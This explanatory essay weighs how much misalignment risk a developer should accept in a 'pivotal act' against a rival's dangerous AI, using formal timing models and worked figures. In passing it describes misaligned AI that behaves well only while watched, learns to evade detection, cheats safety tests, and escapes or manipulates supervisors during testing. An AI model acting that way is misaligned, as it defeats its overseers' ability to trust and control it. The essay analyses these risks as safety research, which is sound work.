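# How much misalignment risk to accept in a decisive AI intervention when waiting is also dangerous

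## The choice between acting now and testing longer

An AI developer that is ahead of its competitors has to decide how long to test a powerful system before using it. Testing can make the system safer, but in the meantime another developer may release something worse. Writers on AI safety have studied this trade-off mostly in its extreme form, where acting too early or too late could cause human extinction or leave people permanently unable to control their future.

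A company might have a lead of about a year, meaning its staff expect a rival to need about that long to deploy a similarly powerful AI. They believe their newest system could stop unsafe deployments elsewhere, perhaps by closing security holes that a dangerous AI would exploit or by helping governments find and halt reckless projects. The system has passed every test so far, but the staff cannot rule out misalignment. It may have picked up goals that nobody intended, and it may behave well only while people are watching. The staff can use it this month or spend the month on more validation, which is testing and study meant to show that people can trust an AI with a given task.

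In a decisive intervention, a developer uses advanced AI to take a large action that ends or sharply reduces the danger from other developers' unsafe AI.

### Pivotal acts

The older name for such an action is "pivotal act". The term dates from a 2015 entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people want). It caught on only after 2020, according to the forum post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*. The definition in Arbital's *Pivotal act* is deliberately narrow and covers only actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The same page illustrates the size of effect required with a card game in which the aces are superintelligences, AIs far more capable than people. Red aces are good and black aces are fatal. Raising the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal, but raising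 the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would not be, though it would be highly desirable.

In one Arbital example that sounds almost harmless, an AI builds a device that scans human brains and runs them as software, even though its makers have barred it from modelling human minds in any detail. Its operators upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives them more than 800 years in one calendar month to work on alignment and check their results. They might still fail, and until they succeeded everyone else's AI would be as dangerous as before, so this is a borderline case of a decisive intervention. Arbital counts it as pivotal because it would change what the outcome mainly depends on.

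Other examples are much rougher. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, has used "burn all GPUs" (destroy the world's AI chips) as his stock illustration, and has said he chose it to be frank about how frightening such acts are. Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, objects to any single institution planning such an act and would rather see many companies and states make the change piece by piece. He does agree with Yudkowsky that preventing every other dangerous AI from coming into existence takes a lot of power, so a system that can do it cannot be made safe by keeping it weak. A perfectly safe AI is easy to make if it need not do anything. Arbital's example is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. The company in the example wants a far more powerful system, so it cannot eliminate the risk by choosing a modest tool.

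### Karnofsky's deployment problem

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), Holden Karnofsky imagines a company called Magma in roughly this position. Magma has good reason to think that it can build transformative AI, powerful enough to reshape the whole economy, within a year. It then has between six months and two years to take special safety measures before there is much chance of someone else deploying such a system. Karnofsky uses the term "deployment problem" for the question of how and when to deploy AI when a developer is unsure about its own system and about how close others are.

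Magma faces danger whether it acts or waits. Action risk is the chance that Magma trains and releases a system that disempowers humanity. A misaligned system might need only unrestricted access to the internet to do this, by exploiting security holes, copying itself and recruiting human helpers. Inaction risk is the chance that someone else builds such a system if Magma's leaders decide it is too dangerous to build. A company willing to deploy a system that Magma would not is probably less careful than Magma.

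He divides the story into three phases. In phase 1, nobody has an AI that is both transformative and reliably aligned. Magma works on getting one while it guards its systems against theft and looks for deals with competitors that would ease the pressure to race. Phase 2 starts when Magma has such a system but less cautious developers still threaten to deploy dangerous ones. Most of Magma's actions in this phase are peaceful, such as patching software, watching for signs of misaligned AI, sharing better alignment methods and helping an international agency enforce safety rules. In phase 3, the danger of a world run by misaligned AI is very low, and the main worry is what people will do with AI that obeys them.

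The boundaries between these phases are blurry, and the hard decision is when to move from phase 1 to phase 2. Magma would have little reason to delay the peaceful measures if it knew its system was aligned, and should not use the system at all if it knew it was misaligned. But "reliably aligned" is a matter of degree, and someone has to decide how much is enough while Magma's lead shrinks.

A developer also has options besides using the AI and testing it further. *Planning for extreme AI risks*, a later plan for a developer also named Magma, lists three possible outcomes for the company: it hands its research over to AI systems at least as trustworthy as its own staff, it joins a long pause agreed on by the leading developers, or it drops out of the race and puts its remaining resources into safety. The plan ranks the coordinated pause first, if it is achievable. The choice between acting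 and testing is stark because such an agreement is assumed to be unavailable.

### Danger from waiting and danger from the step itself

Philosophers who study existential risk distinguish state risks from transition risks. A state risk builds up for as long as one stays in a certain condition. The standard example, used in the reference entry *State vs step risk*, is an asteroid strike. If nobody can deflect asteroids, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. A transition risk, which the entry calls a "step risk", comes from moving from one condition to another and does not generally depend on how long the move takes. State risks are therefore a reason to hurry, whereas transition risks are not, and are a reason to take more time if preparation helps.

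*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery, where the patient may die on the operating table but the untreated disease adds a little more danger every day. For Bostrom, the danger of waiting is largely ordinary death from illness and old age, and his timing models depend on how many people die this way while the world waits. In the Magma case, the danger of waiting comes from other developers. A rival chooses when to take the transition risk of its own launch, but Magma has to treat that launch as an outside risk that builds up the longer it waits, like the risk of an asteroid strike.

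### Four quantities

Four numbers describe the choice.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| q | Residual risk | Probability that the developer's own AI causes a catastrophe if the developer uses it now, after the testing done so far |
| R | Rival risk | Probability of catastrophe if a rival deploys first |
| h | Rival hazard | Chance per month that a rival deploys first, given that none has yet |
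| a | Safety progress | Proportional rate per month at which further work lowers q |

Some invented figures show how these quantities behave. Let q be 10 percent and a be 5 percent a month. One month of work lowers q to 9.5 percent, and a year lowers it to about 5.4 percent. Because a is proportional, each month removes less than the last, from half a percentage point in the first month to a little under 0.3 in the twelfth. Now let h be 8 percent a month. The average wait for a rival is then about a year, but the chance that nobody has moved after twelve months is only about 37 percent. If R is 40 percent, each month of waiting carries a state risk of h times R, or 3.2 percent. The break-even risk, q*, is the level of residual risk at which one more month gains as much as it loses, and its value depends on a, h and R.

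Treating the hazard h as constant is a simplification. In Karnofsky's scenario, the hazard is close to zero for at least six months and then climbs, so the risk added by further testing is small at first and large later.

The four numbers rest on different kinds of evidence, some much better than others. The obvious evidence for q is behaviour under test, but Karnofsky explains why a clean record proves less than it seems to. If developers penalise bad behaviour and start trusting the system once the bad behaviour stops, they may in effect be training it to evade detection and wait until misbehaving would succeed. Such a system passes the same tests as an honest one. Better evidence would come from reading the system's internal states, or from using other AI systems to look for signs of deception in it. In 2022 he wrote that reading internal states was an active area of research, but that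 people could not yet do much of it.

R depends on how careful the most likely rival is, which alignment methods it uses, and how well the rest of the world could contain a bad system once it was loose. Magma can change R without launching anything, for instance by publishing safety methods that even careless developers would adopt. R and q also tend to move together. If Magma finds that its training method produces deceptive systems, and its rivals use similar methods, both estimates get worse, so the finding alone does not settle whether to wait.

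To estimate h, a developer would look at its rivals' computing power, recent models and hiring. It would also look at its own security, since a thief who copies the finished system can erase a year's lead overnight. The hardest number to estimate is probably a. The developer can count the faults it found and fixed last month, but the faults that matter most are the ones a capable system would hide, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

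A test that only provides information should also not count toward a. Before seeing the result, a well-calibrated team expects its estimate of q to stay the same on average. Repairs lower q on average by improving training, removing a dangerous tendency, or tightening limits on what the system can reach. Information has a separate value because it lets the developer call off a launch that would have gone badly.

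### Why a single date

AI systems are rarely deployed all at once. A company uses a new system internally, gives it to a few customers, then to many, and gradually lets it do more without supervision. Bostrom concedes that superintelligence may arrive through a long series of advances and deployments, with no specific moment of launch. He models a single launch because that makes the structure of the trade-off easier to see, and the same structure should carry over to messier cases.

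Treating the choice as a single launch date is less misleading for a decisive intervention than for an ordinary product. At some point the developer gives the system enough reach to affect other people's AI projects around the world, and that is hard to reverse. But a single date leaves out the danger during testing. A misaligned system could escape or manipulate its supervisors before launch, which is why Magma's engineers have to keep fixing the weaknesses that would let it do so. A month of validation with poor containment can therefore carry some action risk of its own.

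### What a "10 percent risk" is a risk of

A value for q means little until one knows which outcome it covers, over what period, and in whose judgment.

Here, catastrophe means human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Published definitions differ from this one and from each other. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) defines it as extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) defines it as an event that kills everyone or permanently sets global welfare to about zero. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, told Andy Fitch in an interview that a lasting worldwide tyranny could also destroy humanity's potential. If a developer used a perfectly obedient AI to set up such a tyranny, that would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, but it would not count toward q because some humans would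 still be in control.

q covers any harm that results from using the system, however late it occurs. This includes a case where the AI carries out the intervention faithfully and then seizes power five years later, but not a catastrophe caused by an unrelated system five years later.

The probability q is the decision-makers' judgment, based on the evidence they have at the time. Ord told Fitch that measuring a 1 percent risk properly might take a thousand trials, and an existential catastrophe can't be repeated. Such probabilities have to rest on the best available evidence and some inductive reasoning. Magma's AI is either misaligned or it isn't, and q expresses its makers' uncertainty about which. An outside evaluator with the same test results could reasonably arrive at a figure three times as high, and a company that wants to go first has a motive to prefer its own lower one.

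Suppose Magma's safety team tells the board that launching now carries a 10 percent risk. If the team means a risk of extinction, the expected number of deaths among people now alive is over 800 million, and every later generation is at stake as well. If it means loss of control, there may be no deaths for a long time, but people could not reverse whatever came next. If it means an accident that kills a billion people and leaves the rest to rebuild, the expected toll is 100 million. Launching at that risk of an accident would be among the most reckless acts in history, yet if the accident were the only danger, the launch's residual risk as defined here would be zero.

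## The argument that a risky intervention can be better than standing by

Considered alone, a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe would rule out almost any action. The argument for accepting such a chance is that holding back is also risky, because the developer is still exposed to whatever its rivals do.

1. If nobody intervenes, a rival will deploy its own powerful AI.
2. The rival's system is more likely to cause a catastrophe than the developer's system is.
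3. The developer's intervention would stop the rival.
4. No safer third course is available.
5. Therefore the developer should intervene, even at a substantial residual risk.

A strict reading of this argument would justify using a system with a 39 percent risk of catastrophe to stop one with a 40 percent risk. Few people could be that confident in all four premises, so a version in which each can be partly true is useful.

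### The act-or-never threshold

Take a developer that must act now or never, and assume for the moment that a rival will certainly deploy if it doesn't act. Never acting then leads to catastrophe with probability R. If the developer acts, its own AI causes a catastrophe with probability q. If that doesn't happen, the intervention removes the rival danger with probability e (for effectiveness). Otherwise the rival deploys after all, and the risk R returns. The total risk from acting is

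q + (1 − q)(1 − e)R

and acting beats never acting when this total is below R. Solving for q gives the act-or-never threshold:

q < eR / (1 − R + eR)

Suppose the risk from doing nothing, R, is 50 percent. An intervention that is certain to work is then worth a residual misalignment risk, q, of up to 50 percent. If the chance that it works, e, is only 50 percent, the limit drops to 33 percent, and if e is 20 percent, it drops to 17 percent. The limit falls because the developer runs the risk q every time but gets the benefit only when the intervention works. If q is 30 percent and e is 20 percent, the total risk is 58 percent, which is worse than doing nothing.

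| Rival risk R | Highest acceptable q at e = 1 | at e = 0.5 | at e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 64% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

When R is small, the threshold is roughly e times R, so halving the effectiveness roughly halves the acceptable risk. When R is close to 100 percent, effectiveness hardly matters, and a very high risk is acceptable even for an intervention that is unlikely to work. The threshold is only an upper limit. Even if acting today is better than never acting, a developer that could act next month may do better to wait for a lower q.

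### Whether a rival would deploy

In a 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky argued that if the leading developers all hold back, they only postpone the problem, unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide. He reasoned that AI chips are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He wrote that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

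But a rival that can deploy may choose not to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, allow that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. They find that certainty implausible and add that a country's own conduct affects whether its opponent races. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the situation a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they believe others will. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China, the rival that worries American officials most, does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

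Companies might hold back too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can push AI capabilities ahead of what safety research supports, at the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. If their capabilities start level with safety research, the firms race forever when the risk is low and a further condition on how they value future profits holds. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both stable. At high risk, restraint is stable but all-out racing is not.

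This makes it harder to believe both that a rival's system is very dangerous and that the rival will certainly deploy it. The greater the danger, the more reason the rival has to stop, so a rival who deploys anyway would have to be someone who doesn't see the danger or doesn't care. Yudkowsky thinks such people already run large AI projects. A developer who is less sure that the rival will deploy can multiply R by p, the probability that it does. If p and R are both 50 percent, the danger from standing by is 25 percent, and an intervention with an even chance of working is worth a residual risk of up to 14 percent instead of 33.

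### Whether the rival's AI is more dangerous

The developer has tested its own system but mostly has to guess about the rival's. If both companies use similar training methods, R may be only slightly higher than q, and then the intervention would have to be almost certain to work.

Much of the public case for building AGI first is about what a rival would do with an AI that obeys it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. Neither R nor q includes the risk of tyranny through an obedient AI.

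If R also included lasting tyranny, q would have to include the chance that the developer, or whoever takes over its system, abuses the power used to intervene. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano points out in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that the overwhelming force needed to impose even a limited policy, such as restricting powerful computers, would also let its holder dictate a new world order.

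### Whether the intervention would work

That kind of force is also a reason to doubt that e is high. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence could give one state a decisive military advantage, other states would rationally treat its development as an existential threat and as grounds for espionage and military intervention. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for an AI developer to take over the world in secret and how strongly governments would respond.

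The advantage may also be smaller than it looks. Rendall and colleagues cite political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents in ways even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They also cite others who expect spies to erase any lead quickly. A developer also can't rehearse the intervention. Yudkowsky himself observes that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at destroying the world's AI chips, since people would notice the early ones.

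A failed attempt could make things worse. Suppose it frightens rivals into cutting their testing and raises R from 50 to 70 percent. At e = 0.5, the highest acceptable q falls from 33 to 23 percent. At e = 0.2, no value of q is acceptable, because even if the developer's AI were perfectly safe, an 80 percent chance of failure times a 70 percent risk after failure would give a total risk of 56 percent, compared with 50 percent for doing nothing.

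### Whether anything safer is available

Besides testing for longer or joining an agreed halt, a developer can use AI for many smaller protective tasks. People who expect gradual progress tend to favour this approach.

Christiano calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned AI systems can speed up alignment research, give convincing demonstrations of what unaligned AI might do, and use up the opportunities an unaligned system would need to grow explosively. Together, these contributions could greatly reduce the danger without any of them being decisive. He expects this to be possible because, before any AI can overpower humanity, somewhat weaker ones will already be doing useful research, and people will have learned a lot from experiments and failures. Critch, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, accepts that involving many institutions makes coordination harder,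 but thinks this approach may require less extreme risk-taking than a single act.

Modest measures can reduce total risk more than a drastic intervention that passes the act-or-never test. Suppose R is again 50 percent. A package of modest measures with an effectiveness (e) of only 0.2 and a residual risk (q) of 2 percent brings the total risk down to 41 percent. A drastic intervention with e = 0.9 and q = 40 percent brings it down to 43 percent, which is still better than doing nothing. If q for the drastic intervention were 30 percent, the total would be about 34 percent, lower than with the modest package.

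Yudkowsky would reject the figure of 0.2, because he thinks weak, safe systems cannot stop others from destroying the world. An AI that improves public debate, for example, would not stop another company from doing so six months later. Gradual progress does not by itself answer this objection. If AI can kill everyone before it can protect anyone, it makes little difference that both abilities grew smoothly.

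Defenders of pivotal acts also reply that if a developer can shut down every competing project, the gradual forecast was wrong in its case, since competitors did not keep pace and regulation did not prevent such a system. Some gradualists accept this point. One critic of pivotal acts, who prefers action by several governments, said he would be much more open to dramatic measures if a single company came close to an AI that could destroy the world.

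AI progress since 2022 has mostly matched the gradualists' predictions. *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, a forum post that works through Yudkowsky's list, finds that Christiano's predictions have held up better. Capabilities have grown step by step, and companies train their models on many short tasks, much as he described. The post also argues that governments could block dangerous AI for more than two years if they were serious, because the most advanced models need ever more resources and many people's cooperation.

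Commenters on the post were less convinced. One argued that danger could rise suddenly even if capability improves steadily, because a slightly better model might be the first able to cheat its safety tests and escape. Another reported that Christiano himself now puts the chance of a slow takeoff at only 40 percent, defining it as the economy doubling over four years before it first doubles in one year. Four years of steady progress are good evidence against an early, sudden leap, but weaker evidence about AI that could shut down every competing project, because nobody has yet observed such a system.

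### Yudkowsky's and Soares's bar

In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept using an AI to carry out a pivotal task if it had less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks almost all of the difficulty lies in getting the risk of killing everyone below near-certainty, and that a team that managed this could probably get it below 5 percent with only slightly more effort.

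Unlike q, his bar counts accidents that humanity would survive and leaves out a loss of control that kills no one. The formula still shows what someone would have to believe to accept a 50 percent risk. The threshold reaches 50 percent only when eR is at least 1 − R. If R is 99 percent, the intervention needs only about a 1 percent chance of working. If R is 90 percent, it needs about an 11 percent chance, and if R is 50 percent, it has to be certain to work. If R is below 50 percent, no intervention is reliable enough.

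Yudkowsky's bar therefore depends on a very high estimate of R. He thinks that AI built with existing techniques would almost certainly kill everyone. His bar is strict by that standard, since with R at 99 percent and e at 0.5, the formula would allow a residual risk of 98 percent. Someone who puts R at 10 percent never has a reason to accept a residual risk above 10 percent. Fifty percent is also an odd rule for launching, because if a little more effort would bring the risk down to 5 percent, a developer at 50 percent should nearly always do that first. The number makes more sense as a description of how hard the problem is.

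Nate Soares, who later co-wrote a book with Yudkowsky, used the same figure to define a "safe" AGI. He prefers the term "alignment" because "safety" suggests that people could win by building something harmless and useless, or that they should never take a risk even when the benefits clearly outweigh it. He compared building a "safe" AGI to finding a probabilistic circuit, which uses randomness and gives the right answer only some of the time. If the circuit is right 51 percent of the time, he argued, it is probably not hard to make it right much more often.

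One reader asked whether two such AIs, launched in parallel universes with small random differences, would have only a 25 percent chance of both killing more than a billion people. The comparison with an unreliable circuit is weak on this point. An engineer can improve such a circuit by running it many times and taking the majority answer, because its errors are independent. But if an AI is misaligned because of a flaw in its training, every copy has the same flaw, so repetition doesn't help. Soares's optimism then has to rest on what the makers would have learned in reaching 50 percent.

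Another reader, appalled, asked whether Soares would release an AI with a 25 percent chance of killing over a billion people. Others answered that this was much better than the odds they expected, and that Soares thought the risk could fall much further. The appalled reader also said the worry reminded him of Y2K, the computer failures people feared at the turn of the millennium. Under the formula, someone with such a low estimate of R is right not to release the AI.

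### Karnofsky's last resort

Karnofsky accepts the comparative argument more reluctantly. In a second piece about Magma, he adds an imaginary international agency that tracks AI projects and tries to stop dangerous ones. If peaceful measures fail, the agency might urge governments to suppress dangerous AI by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and credible threats of military intervention. Advanced AI could help with this, and he hopes any AI used would very likely be safe. But he can imagine Magma and the agency arguing for accepting a real risk of deploying a catastrophically misaligned system, if the alternative is standing by while others deploy theirs. He says this should be "a true last resort".

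He wants a high bar for that decision because each actor is naturally biased towards thinking the world is better off if it acts first. This bias can affect every number in the formula. Suppose honest estimates would be q = 30 percent, R = 40 percent and e = 0.3. The threshold is then 17 percent, so the intervention is far too dangerous. A hopeful developer might adjust each figure slightly in its own favour, to q = 20 percent, R = 50 percent and e = 0.5. The threshold rises to 33 percent, and the same intervention now seems well within it. If several developers could each act alone, the one with the most optimistic estimates is likely to go first, a problem that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

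## When another month of testing stops paying

The act-or-never threshold is too lenient for a developer that could still act next month. How much stricter the threshold should be depends on how fast safety work reduces misalignment risk compared with how fast rivals are catching up.

### Binder's model

Bostrom lists a very simple 2021 model by Damon Binder as one of the forerunners of his own work on timing. In the model, humanity faces a background risk of extinction from nuclear war, engineered diseases or malicious AI, and this risk accumulates until someone launches a superintelligence. An aligned superintelligence removes the risk permanently, while a misaligned one kills everyone. The only aim is to maximise the chance of a good outcome.

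Let h be the background hazard, for now the chance per year of extinction. If h is constant, the chance that humanity is still alive at time t is exp(−ht), a quantity that shrinks by the same proportion every year. Let p(t) be the probability that a system launched at time t is aligned. Success requires surviving until the launch and then launching an aligned system, so

chance of success = exp(−ht) × p(t)

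Waiting raises the second factor and lowers the first. A product of two factors stops growing when the percentage gain in one equals the percentage loss in the other. The chance of survival falls at the proportional rate h, so the best launch date comes when p(t) is growing at that same proportional rate:

p′(t) / p(t) = h

Here p′(t) is the increase in p per unit of time. Before that date, safety work adds more than the background danger takes away.

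To turn this into a level of risk, suppose that the residual risk q, which is 1 − p, falls exponentially at the rate a. Safety work then removes aq of risk per year, and p grows by the same amount. The condition becomes aq / (1 − q) = h, which gives the break-even risk

q* = h / (a + h)

In Binder's example, the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year. The break-even risk is then 0.001 / 0.101, or about 1 percent. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

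The system's initial risk does not appear in the formula, so it affects how long the wait lasts but not the risk level at which it should end. With Binder's figures, a system that starts at 50 percent needs about 39 years of work to reach that level, and one that starts at 5 percent needs about 16. If the hazard never drops below some fixed positive value, waiting forever means certain extinction, so under the model it is always best to launch eventually, however dangerous the system.

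A government that cares mainly about its own survival would use a larger h, because a war could destroy it without ending humanity. If it puts its own hazard at 1 percent a year, the highest launch risk it would accept rises to about 9 percent. Binder points out that this is awkward for people who publish safety techniques. A technique that cuts the launch risk from 12 to 5 percent would make the risk acceptable to this government, though it would still be five times what humanity as a whole should accept.

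### Adding a rival

Binder's background danger kills everyone when it occurs, but a rival's launch leads to catastrophe only with probability R. The extension to this case, which is not Binder's, assumes that the developer's intervention always works if its AI is aligned, and that the developer can no longer act once a rival has deployed. From here on, h is again the rival hazard per month, and both a and h are continuous rates, so the results differ slightly from those with monthly compounding.

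Suppose the developer plans to act at time t. With probability exp(−ht), no rival has moved by then, and the developer succeeds with probability 1 − q(t). Otherwise a rival has gone first, and the world escapes catastrophe with probability 1 − R. Altogether,

chance of success = exp(−ht)(1 − q(t)) + (1 − exp(−ht))(1 − R)

which is the same as

chance of success = (1 − R) + exp(−ht)(R − q(t))

The first term, 1 − R, is the chance of a good outcome if the developer never acts. The second is what the developer can add: the difference in risk between the two systems, multiplied by the chance of being in time. A month of work widens the difference by roughly aq. It also brings a chance h of losing the whole difference, an expected loss of h(R − q). The two balance when aq = h(R − q), so

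q* = hR / (a + h)

If R is 100 percent, this is Binder's formula again.

As long as safety work is making any progress, h / (a + h) is less than one, so q* is below R and being slightly safer than the rival is not enough. When waiting is possible, using a system with a 39 percent risk to stop one with a 40 percent risk makes sense only if h is at least 39 times a, meaning safety work has practically stalled or the rival is about to move.

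The same calculation works for an intervention that might fail. If it succeeds with probability e, and failure leaves the rival's danger unchanged, the break-even risk is the act-or-never threshold multiplied by h / (a + h). With R and e both at 50 percent, that threshold was 33 percent. If a is three times h, the multiplier is one quarter, so the developer should wait until the risk falls to about 8 percent.

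The formula also puts a condition on Yudkowsky's 50 percent bar, if we read it as a bar on q. Even with R at 100 percent, q* reaches 50 percent only if h is at least as large as a.

### A worked example

Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of deploying each month and its system has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The developer's own system starts with a residual risk of 40 percent, which safety work lowers by 15 percent a month. Then q* is 0.05 × 0.5 / 0.20, or 12.5 percent, and the developer's risk falls to that level after 7.8 months.

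| Month of action | Residual risk q | Chance that no rival has deployed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 100% | 60% |
| 4 | 22% | 82% | 73.0% |
| 7.8 | 12.5% | 68% | 75.4% |
| 12 | 6.6% | 55% | 73.8% |
| 24 | 1.1% | 30% | 64.7% |

At the start, work removes 6 percentage points of risk a month. The expected loss from waiting is only half a point a month, because the rival's system is 10 points more dangerous than the developer's. As the developer's system improves, there is less risk left to remove and more to lose if the rival acts first. At 7.8 months, both rates are just under 1.9 points a month.

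The best plan still has about a one in three chance of losing the race. A developer that follows it and loses in month 6 has not necessarily made a mistake, because acting at the start would have given a lower chance of success.

The exact date matters less than one might expect. Acting in month 4 is about 2.5 percentage points worse than acting on the best date, and acting in month 12 is about 1.6 points worse. Large errors are much worse. A developer that insists on a 1 percent risk has to wait two years and loses more than 10 points, which is most of what it could have gained by waiting.

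The bar is proportional to R, so a developer with a less dangerous rival has to wait longer. If R were 10 percent, q* would be 2.5 percent and the wait about 18 months. For the first nine months, the developer's own system would be more dangerous than the rival's, and using it would be worse than letting the rival go first.

### How the pace of safety work changes the wait

Faster safety work always lowers the bar, but it does not always lengthen the wait. With the other figures unchanged:

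| Safety progress a, per month | Break-even risk q* | Best wait in months | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42% | 0 | 60% |
| 3% | 31% | 8.2 | 62% |
| 6% | 23% | 9.4 | 67% |
| 15% | 12.5% | 7.8 | 75% |
| 60% | 3.8% | 3.9 | 88% |

If testing reduces the risk by 1 percent a month, the risk is already below the acceptable level when work begins. Another month would remove about 0.4 points of risk but add about half a point in expected losses to the rival, so the developer should act at once. At 60 percent a month, the acceptable level is far lower, but the risk falls so quickly that the system reaches it in less than four months. The longest waits, a little over nine months, come at around 5 or 6 percent a month, when progress is fast enough to justify waiting but still takes months to bring the risk down to the acceptable level. Bostrom finds the same pattern in a model where the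 harm from waiting is mostly ordinary deaths.

A long wait can gain very little. At 3 percent a month, the developer should wait more than eight months, but doing so raises its chance of success by only about 2 percentage points. At 15 percent a month, the developer should wait slightly less time, but the case for waiting is much stronger. The choice is harder when the developer does not know *a*.

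Progress is also unlikely to be steady. Bostrom expects the fastest gains in the first weeks or months after a powerful system exists, because researchers can then study that system instead of weaker predecessors and can use its abilities to help. He expects perhaps another year of fairly fast progress, then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. In his models, the best choice is often a deliberate pause at this stage, lasting months or a few years.

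The rival formula leads to similar advice if a can change over time. Suppose safety work lowers the risk by 30 percent a month for three months and by 5 percent a month afterwards. The bar for acting is about 7 percent during those three months, then jumps to 25 percent. The system's risk is 16 percent by then, so the developer should act at the end of month 3. The risk was already below 25 percent in month 2, but acting then would have meant giving up another month of 30 percent reduction.

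### When the hazard is not constant

With a constant hazard, a rival that has not yet deployed has the same chance of deploying each month. If that chance is 5 percent, the average time until deployment is 20 months, but waiting is dangerous because there is a 22 percent chance that the rival deploys within five.

Now suppose the developer knows that the rival will deploy in exactly 20 months, the same as the earlier average. Waiting until just before that date does no harm in this model, which leaves out escapes during testing and deaths from ordinary causes. When a is 15 percent, the wait reduces the residual risk to 2 percent, so the chance of success is 98 percent instead of 75. Knowing the rival's schedule would help the developer a great deal, even if the rival were no slower than it had feared. But if the date were wrong by a week and the rival moved first, the chance of a good outcome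 would drop to 50 percent.

Karnofsky's Magma is somewhere between these two cases. Suppose the hazard it faces is zero for six months, then rises by one percentage point a month, starting at 1 percent in month 7. While the hazard is zero, the bar is also zero, and the developer should keep working however low the risk gets. The bar then rises to about 6 percent in month 8 and 14 percent in month 12. In the worked example, the system's falling risk meets the rising bar after about nine and a half months, at 9.6 percent, and the chance of success is 88 percent.

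The looser bar in later months matters most if the work goes badly. A system that still carried a 14 percent risk in month 9 would need more work, because the bar would be about 8 percent. In month 12, the same risk would be just acceptable because each further month of work would have become more dangerous, not because the developer had become more reckless.

Comparing one month with the next can give the wrong answer if the hazard is about to fall. Suppose a rival's hazard is 20 percent for the next month, perhaps because it is deciding whether to join a treaty, and only 1 percent a month after that. The developer's system has a 20 percent risk, which is below this month's bar of 29 percent, so the formula recommends acting now. That gives an 80 percent chance of success. But waiting through the dangerous month and then working for another 11 gives about 84 percent, even after counting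 the chance that the rival moves during the first month. Binder notes that, for this reason, the condition for the best date is only local. When the hazard may drop, a developer has to compare whole plans.

Background danger seems more likely to rise than fall around the time AI becomes powerful enough for a decisive intervention. Bostrom expects that any sudden change then would probably be for the worse, because somewhat weaker systems could already help people make biological weapons or raise the stakes between states enough to cause a major war.

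### Estimating the hazard from current leads

The closest thing to data on h comes from measurements of how far some AI developers trail others. Most of these compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the best proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long ago a publicly available proprietary model first matched an open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

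*Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, puts the average gap between open-weight models and the frontier at about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. Gaps in hacking ability tend to be longer. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate hacking tasks, and the seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, where a model has to plan and carry out many steps in a row. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that by October a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on a different index.

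*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how a system would perform on something new, as a decisive intervention would be.

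These comparisons may also leave out the most important rival, because a leading American company's closest competitor is usually another American company with a proprietary model. In the spring of 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within about 3 points of one another on Epoch AI's index of general ability, which is less than the uncertainty in each score. The average gap between proprietary and open-weight models was 8 points, or about four months. At the same pace, 3 points would be about six weeks. Developers may also have stronger unreleased models, as Raschka points out, so public scores can overstate or understate the leader's advantage.

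Leads can change quickly too. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that China's lag could grow to as much as nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Barry's later measurement is at the bottom of that range.

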